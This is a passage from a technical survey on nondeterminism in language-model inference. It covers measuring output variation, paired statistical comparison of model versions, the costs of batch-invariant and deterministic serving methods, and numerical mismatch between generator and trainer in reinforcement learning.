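The inference environment I consists of the batch, load, hardware and kernels. T_n(I) is the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free system's outputs would vary as much as the real system's do in that environment. The background temperature T_bg is the average of T_n(I) over all the environments in which a request might run.

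The comparison with temperature makes some sense because a very low temperature also mostly affects near-ties. At a temperature of 0.05, with only two candidate tokens, one that trails by 0.125 logits is chosen about 8% of the time. If it trails by a whole logit, it is chosen about twice in a billion draws.

No ideal system exists, so Messina and Scotta used a small local model as a reference. They asked GPT-4.1 nano each of 200 questions 100 times at temperature 0, with answers of at most 32 tokens, and recorded the share of the most common answer to each question. They then ran the reference model, SmolLM3-3B, at a range of temperatures to find the one that gave the most similar distribution of shares. The best match was 0.05. With Llama-3.2-3B as the reference it was 0.10, and they averaged the two to get 0.075. In a smaller test with 30 questions, the estimates were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0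 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These were pilot experiments, and the numbers are not yet good enough to rank providers. Changing the reference model doubled the estimate for GPT-4.1 nano. The result of 0 for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from at most 960 token positions (30 answers of up to 32 tokens), which may have contained no near-ties. Long answers would be a much harder test. Background temperature is more promising for comparing one service with itself, for instance at night and at peak load, using the same prompts and reference models.

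### Current hosted models

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject a temperature setting, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the same for Claude Opus 5. Repeated runs of these models therefore measure sampling and serving variation together. Users experience this combined variation, but measuring it doesn't show how much a provider could remove by changing its kernels.

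Answers to the same question vary a lot when measured by exact text. *Ask Again* (2026) put identical questions repeatedly to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Even ignoring capitalization and spacing, at most 0.062% of pairs of answers to the same question were identical. The study also compared the ranked lists in the answers, using a score that is 1 for identical lists and gives more weight to the top items. Pairs of answers from the same model version averaged 0.953 on ChatGPT and 0.685 on Gemini, so ChatGPT's lists stayed nearly the same even though its wording almost never repeated. Gradual changes to the services are unlikely to explain the variation, because most repeat questions were asked within minutes of each other and the time between two answers was almost unrelated to how similar they were.

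Scores on difficult exams have been fairly steady. *ScienceArena* (2026) ran three models three times each on that year's international physics and chemistry olympiads. GPT-5.5 got the same physics score every time, and its chemistry scores were within 1.5 points of each other, out of 60. Claude Opus 4.7 varied the most, by 2.5 points out of 30 in physics and almost 5 out of 60 in chemistry. Three runs are too few to establish the full range. Some of the spread may come from the marking, because another model graded the answers. When six model graders each marked a fixed set of answers three times, each gave the same mark all three times to between 90 and 97% of the items.

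The broadest recent evidence on frontier models comes from Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter rule, a model passed a family only if it answered all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in all, and the same five models passed an average of 86% of families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4% under this rule, and that Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among the top five, passed 73.7% of families.

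The 86% mixes repeated tries with reworded questions. A model that always answers three variants correctly and always fails the fourth will fail the family, even though its answer to each variant never changes. The mistakes also cluster in certain families. If they were independent, a model that got 97% of answers right would pass only 0.97^16, or 61%, of families, far below the actual 86%. The drop from 97% to 86% is good evidence that a single try overstates reliability, but it doesn't measure nondeterminism.

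*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times in identical words. In a separate analysis, it asked five variants of each question, also 30 times each. The first set measures how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and the second adds the effect of changing the question.

### Telling a real change from noise

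Variation in answers matters when deciding whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, points out that when sampling is on, the scores from two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

Take an invented example. A company has 500 test questions. The old version gets 400 right and the new one 410, a gain of two percentage points. If the company treats these as two separate totals, the standard error of the difference is

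√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 500) = 2.5 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true gain could be anywhere from −2.9 to 6.9 points.

Both versions answered the same questions, though, and the company can use that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference question by question. Suppose the new version corrects 35 of the old one's mistakes and makes 25 new ones. The other 440 questions have a difference of zero. The standard error is now

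√(((35 + 25) / 500 − 0.02²) / 500) = 1.5 points

This paired comparison narrows the interval to between −1.0 and 5.0 points, with no additional runs. It still includes zero.

To find out how many of those 60 changes come from the new version, the company runs the old version a second time. If 40 answers change between right and wrong, 20 in each direction, most of the 60 changes could be ordinary noise. Running each version ten times and averaging the results for each question reduces the variance from that noise to a tenth. If the average gain is still two points and the new version is as noisy as the old, the standard error of the gain falls to just under one point.

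| Comparison | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, separate totals | 2.0 | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| One run each, question by question | 2.0 | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| Ten runs each, question by question | 2.0 | 0.1 to 3.9 |

Only the last comparison supports the claim that the new version is better, and it does so narrowly. More runs would barely help, because the 500 questions are themselves a sample. Even an infinite number of runs would leave an interval of 0.3 to 3.7, so the company needs more questions to be more certain.

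The company also has to avoid counting ten answers to one question as ten independent questions. In this example, that mistake would give the old version's score a standard error of 0.6 points instead of the correct 1.6. *evalci* cites cases where the correct figure is more than three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, which would alter the behaviour the company wants to measure.

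The second run of the old version also shows that an average can stay flat while individual answers change. It scored exactly 80% both times, although 40 of the 500 questions had a different result. Gains and losses usually cancel only approximately. If 40 answers change at random, the score typically moves by about √40, or six questions, which is 1.3 points. At the same rate, 400 answers would change on a test of 5,000 questions, but the score would typically move by only 0.4 points. A larger test gives a steadier average without making any single answer more stable. An evaluator who cares about individual users should therefore report the number of changed answers alongside the change in score.

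Comparing a model with itself is also a good check on the statistics, because there is no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test of this kind. A method with 95% intervals should report a difference in about one such test in twenty. If it does so much more often, its error bars are too small.

Showing the opposite, that an update changed nothing important, requires a separate test. An interval from −1.0 to 5.0 includes zero, but it also includes a gain of five points. The company should decide in advance what difference it can tolerate. If that is two points either way, it should accept the versions as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −2.0 and 2.0, as an interval from −1.0 to 1.5 does.

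## Making inference repeatable and what it costs

Anyone who runs a model on their own servers can now remove most of the variation that batching causes by serving each request alone, fixing the order of addition inside every kernel, checking tokens after generating them, or keeping every batch the same shape. These methods offer different guarantees, and they vary widely in how much they reduce performance.

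Converting speeds into prices makes the costs easier to compare. If a GPU costs P dollars an hour and produces R tokens per second, a million tokens cost

1,000,000 × P / (3,600 × R)

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 1,000 tokens per second works out at about $0.56 per million. Halving the speed doubles the price.

### One request at a time

With dynamic batching turned off, every kernel works on a single request, so other users' traffic cannot change how the kernel groups its additions. This needs no new software. Patodiya's two matching runs used this setup, with caching also turned off.

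The drawback of running one request at a time is that requests no longer share one loading of the model's weights. At $2 an hour and the speeds Verma measured for Qwen3-8B, a million tokens cost $3.97 with one request at a time and $0.03 with a full batch. Gond and colleagues therefore rule out the method for real services.

For a small job, the cost of repeatable inference hardly matters. A regression test of 500 answers, each 500 tokens long, takes half an hour and costs about a dollar at Verma's single-request speed of about 140 tokens per second. The operator still has to turn off prefix caching and use the same type of GPU each time.

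### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab kept batching and replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones. Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention all need them because each adds up long rows of numbers.

Normalization rescales the numbers for each token to keep them in a manageable range. The common version, RMSNorm, needs the sum of their squares. A kernel can make that sum repeatable by always computing each token's row on a single GPU core. This works well for a large batch, but a batch of three rows leaves nearly all the cores idle. The kernel could instead always split each row, but then it would do unnecessary additions for a large batch. *CoRun* points out that any fixed strategy must therefore be inefficient for either small or large batches. Gond and colleagues found Thinking Machines' RMSNorm kernel up to 50% slower than the standard one, and a plain Python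 version in SGLang up to seven times slower.

The matrix multiplication kernel uses the same tile size for all batches and does not use split-K. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, it was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library. The slowdown was greatest for very small batches, which have too few tiles to occupy the GPU.

Attention is harder to make repeatable, because a kernel without split-KV would leave much of the GPU idle during decode. The solution is to fix the size of the parts of the cache and let the cache's length determine how many there are. With the size fixed at 256, a cache of 1,000 entries always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. The number of available cores affects how soon the parts are ready, but not their contents or the order in which the kernel combines them.

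The engine also has to respect those boundaries when it splits long prompts to fit them alongside other work. LMSYS gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens each, a limit of 8,192 tokens per step and a fixed part size of 2,048. By default, the engine fills the step with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt's second part after 144 tokens, a point that depends on the length of the first prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode instead stops at the last full part and leaves the rest for the next step.

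Thinking Machines Lab timed a set of requests on vLLM. The default kernels took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42. The improved version took 62% longer than the default, a 38% loss of throughput. If the default cost $0.60 per million tokens, the deterministic version would cost $0.97.

### The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM

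SGLang adopted these kernels within weeks and made them work with CUDA graphs, which record a long sequence of kernels and launch it as a unit. That alone made deterministic inference about 2.8 times faster. LMSYS then timed 256 requests on Qwen3-8B with three interchangeable attention libraries. The table shows how much longer the deterministic mode took than the normal one.

| Attention library | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 8,192 in, 8,192 out |
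|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 42.6% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| FlashAttention 3 | 27.2% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
| Triton | 55.1% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

LMSYS's headline figure of 34.35% is the average of the first two rows. Triton's average is 48%. In a separate test with 50 trials, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced only one distinct output in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because of the slowdown.

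vLLM has a similar mode, which an operator turns on with one environment variable. In late November 2026, vLLM's documentation still described it as a beta feature. It runs on recent Nvidia and AMD data-centre GPUs and some Intel ones, and the developers have tested it on a long list of models, including DeepSeek-R1, the Llama 3 series and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For models spread over several GPUs, it also fixes the order in which the GPUs combine their partial sums. The documentation warns of slower performance but gives no figure.

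In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether the repeatable inference modes in vLLM and SGLang keep the logits identical when a server changes the batch, cuts the prompt into different chunks, reuses a cached opening, or processes a token during prefill instead of decode. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons, and so did SGLang's with FlashAttention 3. SGLang's mode with Triton matched on only 3 of the 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, because it uses different calculations for the two stages.

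On Google's Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list, both engines' modes failed some comparisons in all four categories, whichever attention library they used. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest sequence in the batch to determine whether it must enforce that window, and the result affects how it divides the work. One user's long request can therefore still change the arithmetic for another user's short request in the same batch.

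These tests compared logits, so many of the mismatches would not have changed the wording of the answer. Qin and colleagues also say the mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the modes may be working as their developers intended. But an operator who needs identical logits should run this kind of test on the exact model and settings in use.

Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, and proved that it is deterministic. One proof covers the scheduler and the cache, and shows that each cache entry equals what the engine would compute for that text from scratch, so reusing an entry cannot change the result. Another checks that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order for a token, whatever the batch. The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, including Gemma3-4B.

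The guarantee required 65,000 lines of proof for about 14,000 lines of engine code. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as specified. It covers determinism but not correctness, so an engine that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy the definition. Vosti decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or the default mode of either engine.

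### Repeatable sampling

Batch-invariant kernels make the logits repeatable, but above temperature 0 the random draw must be repeatable too. According to LMSYS, setting a seed is not enough, because the standard sampling function in PyTorch, the software library these engines are built on, gives different results when the batch changes.

SGLang replaces it with a method that adds random noise to each logit and takes the highest total. For candidate token i, the total is

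z_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here z_i is the logit, T is the temperature and u_i is a number between 0 and 1. With this noise, known as Gumbel noise, the chance that a token gets the highest total is exactly its softmax probability. SGLang computes the noise from the request's seed with a hash function, so the same seed always gives the same noise.

The customer-support assistant from the first section shows how this works. Suppose that at temperature 1 the seed gives the values of u in this table:

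| Action | Logit | u | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.50 | 0.3 | −0.19 | 2.31 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 3.60 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| Deny | −1.00 | 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

With this seed, the assistant escalates every time. Over many seeds, it still looks up the order 63.7% of the time. The method keeps the variety that sampling is meant to provide and lets a developer replay any draw. It adds very little overhead compared with the slower kernels.

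A seed doesn't make the logits repeatable, though. If rounding changes them and two tokens have nearly equal totals, the same seed can select a different token. This may be why trendig still got 26 different answers from GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed seed.

### LLM-42: checking tokens afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request on the server, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid this. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them only for requests that ask for deterministic output.

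Most ordinary kernels are already position-invariant, so a checking step that always processes the same number of tokens gives repeatable results without new matrix-multiplication kernels.

With a window of four tokens, LLM-42 works like this:

1. Prefill produces the first token of the answer. LLM-42 does not mix the prompt with arbitrary other prompts, so this token is repeatable.
2. The fast kernels generate three more tokens in an ordinary, changing batch. These are only candidates, and the user doesn't see them yet.
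3. The verifier runs all four tokens through the model in one pass of fixed shape. For each position, it computes which token should come next.
4. If the three candidates match the verifier's tokens, LLM-42 accepts them. It also accepts a fourth new token, which the verifier has computed along the way.
5. If the second candidate doesn't match, LLM-42 keeps the first, puts the verifier's token in place of the second and discards the third. Generation resumes from there.
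6. In both cases, the verifier's keys and values replace those that the fast kernels stored in the KV cache.

The last step is necessary even when every token matches, because the fast kernels may have produced the right tokens but stored slightly different numbers. Those numbers could change the choice between nearly tied tokens later in the answer. Each pass yields at least one new token, so generation can't get stuck.

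Checking is much faster than generating, because the verifier handles the whole window in parallel, as in prefill. Longer windows make better use of the GPU but waste more work after a mismatch. With windows of 32 tokens, LLM-42 regenerated about 7% of tokens, compared with 46% for windows of 256. The system therefore groups short windows from several requests into one pass.

In the test that shows the advantage best, 11 requests ran at once on Llama-3.1-8B, and only one needed a deterministic answer. The prices assume a single GPU at $2 an hour.

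| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 requests in normal mode | 931 | $0.60 |
| One deterministic request, batch-invariant kernels | 415 | $1.34 |
| One deterministic request, LLM-42 | 911 | $0.61 |

Batch-invariant kernels cut each user's speed from about 85 tokens per second to 38, although ten of the 11 users had not asked for repeatable output. LLM-42 kept the speed at about 83.

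The results are less clear when every request has to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower in the other, but *CoRun* found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. Differences in the share of tokens discarded may explain part of the disagreement. Gond and colleagues regenerated at most 11% of tokens in their offline tests on Llama-3.1-8B, while *CoRun* measured rejection rates of 18% on Qwen3-8B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The rate was probably higher on Qwen3-30B-A3B because it is a mixture-of-experts model, so rounding can also change which experts process a token.

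Each check in the prototype also briefly pauses all requests, including ordinary ones. Because prefill and decode add numbers in different orders, LLM-42 cannot reuse cached prefixes between requests or between turns of a conversation, which is a serious drawback for agents.

### CoRun: keeping the batch the same shape

*CoRun*, from researchers at Nanjing University, Peking University and Tencent, also uses position-invariant kernels, but it controls the batch shape from the start, so there is nothing to check or discard.

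CoRun processes each prompt alone during prefill, so the results cannot depend on other prompts. During decode it always runs a batch of the same size, 256 in the tests, and fills any empty slots with dummy tokens. Two operations are not position-invariant, so CoRun turns off split-KV during decode and combines partial sums from different GPUs in a fixed tree. It also ties the random-number generator to the request rather than the slot, so a request keeps its own random numbers when it moves to another slot.

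The researchers state the guarantee as a contract:

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

Y is the output, x the prompt and s the seed. C is the set of other requests running at the same time, p the request's position in the batch and a the order in which requests arrived. The equation means that C, p or a can change without changing the output, as long as the model, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same.

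The proof goes token by token. Two runs of the same request start with identical logits and cache entries because each prompt goes through prefill alone. If the runs are identical before a given step, the fixed shape and position-invariant kernels give them identical logits at that step. The same random number then selects the same token, so they are still identical before the next step.

The experimental check was small, using 32 prompts on each of three models and at most eight output tokens per prompt. But it compared log-probabilities exactly, which reveals far more than comparing the output tokens. The contract does not cover what the server has cached from earlier requests, so an operator who uses prefix caching has to test its effect separately.

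For a batch of 32 requests, one decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. At a fixed GPU price, a decoded token therefore costs 1.7 times as much with CoRun and 4.6 times as much with batch-invariant kernels. In a breakdown for Qwen3-235B, most of the extra time from batch-invariant kernels came from matrix multiplication. Attention added 14 milliseconds and normalization only 0.2.

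Over complete workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gain was smallest on a trace of real traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In that test, CoRun processed prompts one after another for the first 30 seconds before decoding anything. Towards the end, only one long request remained, and CoRun kept processing 255 dummy tokens alongside it.

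The fixed batch size makes CoRun a poor choice for a chatbot with little traffic. With one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the padded batch size exceeded 64. It suits large offline jobs, such as running a benchmark, where nearly every slot is in use.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into a frontier-scale open model to get bitwise agreement between training and inference. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token. The report claims "minimal performance overhead" for the kernels.

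For attention, DeepSeek gave up split-KV and assigned each sequence to a single core. This wastes capacity when the number of sequences is slightly larger than the number of cores. On a GPU with 114 cores, a batch of 120 sequences fills every core once and then leaves six sequences for a second round, in which 108 cores sit idle. DeepSeek therefore wrote a second kernel for that round, which spreads each remaining sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel. The two kernels produce bitwise identical results, so the engine can use whichever is faster.

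For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM, and dropped split-K in most cases. DeepSeek reports that further optimizations let the new code match or beat standard split-K in most major scenarios. One multiplication still uses split-K because its output is only 24 numbers wide and most of the GPU would otherwise be idle. Its kernel writes out each partial sum separately, and another kernel adds them in a fixed order.

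The report calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding "negligible" but gives no number, so the result is hard to compare with the others. The design does show that a kernel can split the work and still add in a fixed order. Much of the overhead elsewhere comes from kernels that don't split the work at all, because nobody has written a version that splits it in a fixed order. But few operators have engineering teams like DeepSeek's, and the kernels have to suit the particular model and GPU.

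### Repeatable answers on different GPUs

All the methods so far assume the same type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues compared outputs across GPU types by running three models on four benchmarks, with greedy decoding, on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31 and 100% of the problems in each benchmark.

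LayerCast, an earlier remedy by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it reduced the differences to at most 0.51% of problems. It could not guarantee that there would be none, because each GPU still added the numbers in its own order.

More precision reduces the number of flips, but only bit-identical results eliminate them. About 1% of tokens had a gap of less than 0.1 logits between the top two candidates, and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. The number of near-ties shrinks roughly in proportion to the gap, so reducing rounding noise tenfold reduces flips about tenfold.

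Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, makes the results of the linear layers, which do most of the model's arithmetic, identical across the three GPUs. It uses the GPU's standard 32-bit circuits instead of the tensor cores and skips autotuning, the common practice of timing several versions of a kernel on each machine and keeping the fastest. When the researchers ran the same tuning search on all three GPUs, it picked the same version for only three of nine matrix shapes.

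ReproFuse removed all differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one problem differed because ReproFuse does not yet control the attention kernel. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits and converts them on the chip. But it does not use the tensor cores, which are the H100's main advantage, and most layers ran faster on the cheaper L40S. Getting identical answers across different types of machine therefore costs more than getting them on one type, and expensive GPUs are worse value for this purpose.

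A separate fix covers changes in the number of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes* arranges the additions within and between GPUs in one fixed tree, so the grouping stays the same when a model moves from two GPUs to four.

The same experiments revealed a cause of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so the prompts changed when a test ran past midnight. That change alone made up to 37.6% of the answers differ between GPUs. Keeping the date constant avoided the problem without reducing performance.

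### Kernels written by AI

Engineers increasingly have AI agents write GPU kernels. The agents usually keep a kernel if it is fast and its output is within a small tolerance of the right answer. A kernel can pass that test and still give slightly different results for the same input in different batches. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published AI-written kernels that process batches and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. One attention kernel used the number of requests to calculate how many parts to split the cache into.

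Bao and colleagues added two checks to the agents' working loop. One scans the code for places where the batch size affects how the kernel divides its additions. The other runs the same input in several batches and compares the output bits. When a kernel fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. With three agents, the share of correct kernels that were also batch-invariant rose from 67.6% to 91.9%. The kernels kept 91.8% of their average speed-up, and one of the agents produced slightly faster code than before.

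Together, the checks caught 92% of the known violations in a test set, so they can still miss some. Comparing outputs alone caught only 55%, so matching outputs across a few batches are weak evidence that a kernel is batch-invariant. Still, if agents can find repeatable kernels while giving up about 8% of the speed-up, the shortage of engineers able to write them may soon matter less.

### Why the published overheads differ so much

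Published overheads range from about 2% to a 74% loss of throughput. Part of the spread comes from the units, since a 74% loss of throughput means the same work takes almost four times as long. The table converts the main results into time per token relative to the default mode in the same test.

| Method | Test | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | One deterministic request in 11 | 1.02 |
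| SGLang deterministic mode | LMSYS, average of six timings | 1.3 |
| SGLang deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues, eight offline workloads | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab, improved version | 1.6 |
| CoRun | One decode step, 32 requests | 1.7 |
| SGLang deterministic mode | One deterministic request in 11 | 2.2 |
| Batch-invariant mode in vLLM | *CoRun*, worst workload | 3.8 |
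| Batch-invariant kernels | *CoRun*, one decode step, 32 requests | 4.6 |

Kernel quality accounts for much of what remains. Thinking Machines Lab's matrix-multiplication kernel lost about 20% of performance compared with cuBLAS in the lab's own test. When Gond and colleagues tested the lab's kernels on a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 63%, partly because the kernels don't use some of the H100's newer features. Both figures are correct, but they are a poor guide to the performance of a well-tuned kernel such as DeepSeek's.

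The model affects the slowdown because it determines the matrix shapes. Giving up split-K slows multiplication most when each sum is long and there are few sums. In the most extreme case that *CoRun* measured, a batch-invariant multiplication took 36 times as long as the standard one. *CoRun* also tested throughput on much larger models than LMSYS or Gond and colleagues did, so the 74% loss does not contradict SGLang's figures.

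LLM-42's 2% overhead is the lowest in the table because only one of the 11 requests on the server had to be deterministic, and the other ten skipped the check. An operator who needs every answer to be repeatable should expect a higher overhead.

Throughput tests can also understate the effect on waiting times. In Gond and colleagues' offline tests, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by at most 36%. They then sent requests at a steady rate, as users would. At 12 requests per second, the median time to complete an answer rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, and the slowest one per cent of requests took more than 71 seconds, up from about 17. Once a slower server falls behind, requests queue up and the delay grows quickly. A provider that runs its GPUs close to capacity would have to buy more of them to maintain its response times.

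## Numerical mismatch in reinforcement learning

Model developers also want repeatable arithmetic because small numerical differences between two programs can ruin a training run. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program scores the answer. An update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

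In reinforcement learning, one program, the generator, writes answers with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, and another, the trainer, computes the update and sends new weights back (Chen, Cheang and Patel, *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, 2026). The update assumes that both programs assign the same probability to each token. They load the same weights, but their kernels group additions differently, so the probabilities differ slightly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The generator wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but the trainer's top choice after "states" was a colon and a new line.

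### On-policy and off-policy training

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model viewed as a set of probabilities for what to write next. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the same policy that the update is changing. It is off-policy when they come from a different one, such as an earlier version of the model. If μ is the generator's policy and π the trainer's, the importance ratio for a token y_t is

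ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / μ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt and y_<t is the answer so far. A ratio of 1.01 means the trainer gives the token 1% more probability than the generator did. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios.

KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies are overall:

KL(μ‖π) = Σ_y μ(y) ln(μ(y) / π(y))

This is the average of log(μ/π) over the answers the generator would write. It is zero only if the two programs assign the same probability to every answer.

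Suppose the trainer assigns each token in a 100-token answer a probability 1% higher than the generator did. The ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's for the whole answer is then 1.01^100, or about 2.7.

Real mismatches partly cancel because probabilities must add up to one. If the trainer gives some tokens more probability than the generator does, it must give others less, so the trainer's probability divided by the generator's averages exactly 1 over the generator's own samples. If errors of about 1% per token fall randomly on either side, the log of this ratio for the whole answer typically grows with the square root of the answer's length. After 100 tokens, it is about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, which changes the ratio by about 10%. A factor of 2.7 takes about 10,000 tokens, but reasoning models do write answers that long.

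Rare large errors can do more damage than typical ones. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability between the training and inference programs was small, but the largest in a batch was close to 1, which changes a token's probability by a factor of about 2.7. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a median mismatch of zero in a mixture-of-experts model, but many more extreme values than in a model without experts. The extreme values grew when the two programs picked different experts in more layers.

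### Does the mismatch cause training to fail?

Thinking Machines Lab compared three versions of a training run with automatically checked answers. Without correction, training became unstable. Weighting the updates by the importance ratio stabilised it. Training was also stable when the generator and trainer produced bitwise-identical results, which kept the KL divergence between them at zero.

The comparison is good evidence that the mismatch caused the instability in that setup. It doesn't show that exact matching is better than statistical correction, since both worked. One experiment also can't show how often other training runs would fail for the same reason.

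*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tested this more thoroughly by building VeXact, a generator that shares its kernels and model code with the trainer, and comparing it with ordinary vLLM. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until step 280 and then declined, where a step is one round of generating answers and updating the weights. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. VeXact also remained stable on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with three random seeds.

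Such small errors can do this even though many of them cancel. The researchers' explanation is that training can exploit quirks in the trainer's arithmetic that the generator doesn't share, so an update that counts as an improvement in that arithmetic may not improve the answers. They found that during the first ten steps of a run with the mismatch, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction (for example, a token from a good answer became less likely), compared with none with VeXact.

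### Matching the generator to the trainer

A training run can be repeatable without being on-policy. LMSYS and the developers of slime, an open-source training framework, ran the same reinforcement learning twice on Qwen3-8B and got identical curves. Repeatability is useful for debugging, but the generator and trainer could have differed in the same way both times. LMSYS listed true on-policy training as future work. Another framework, verl, has a similar deterministic mode. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* says the mode typically reduces throughput by 10 to 30%, or more if a second model scores the answers, and recommends leaving it off in production.

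In November 2025, the vLLM team and the developers of TorchTitan, a PyTorch training framework, made the two programs produce matching numerical results. They checked every kernel that computes the logits, used vLLM's batch-invariant versions in the trainer, and wrote the code needed to backpropagate through them. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a test with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The KL divergence between the two programs stayed at 0.0, and the model reached a higher reward within 100 steps than it did with mismatched kernels. But the matched run was 2.4 times slower, and the teams had to maintain two copies of the model code because a change to either could break the match.

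The software has since become much faster. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports cutting generation from 262 seconds to 5.4 and training from 157 to 17.1, with matching numerics. Much of the gain came from removing overhead in a slow early version, so these figures don't show how much time matching itself adds.

*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) measured the slowdown from exact matching on a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using the SkyRL framework and eight H100s. The average step took 25% longer, rising from 1,225 seconds to 1,534, and reward did not meaningfully improve over 50 steps. This doesn't rule out a later benefit, since the vLLM comparison on the 30-billion-parameter model only began to decline after step 280.

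Matching training and inference numerically is also harder for some newer designs. Some layers of Qwen3.5 use one algorithm for training and prefill and another for decode. The two are mathematically equivalent but round differently. The TorchTitan team used the decode algorithm throughout. According to Jiang, this slowed mathematics runs by a factor of two to three and an agent task by a factor of about five. Jiang's alternative computes chunks of the text in parallel and takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the usual code for those layers.

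GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, may be the largest model with a published comparison. Jiang cites a report from the hosting company Fireworks in which the trainer discarded about 45% of tokens because of the mismatch, and the reward collapsed around step 20. In a run with bitwise matching, the trainer discarded no tokens and training stayed stable.

### Using FP16 instead of bfloat16

Changing the number format also reduces the mismatch, with less overhead. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing bfloat16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 stores ten binary digits after the leading 1 instead of seven, so its numbers are eight times more closely spaced. The next number above 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in bfloat16.

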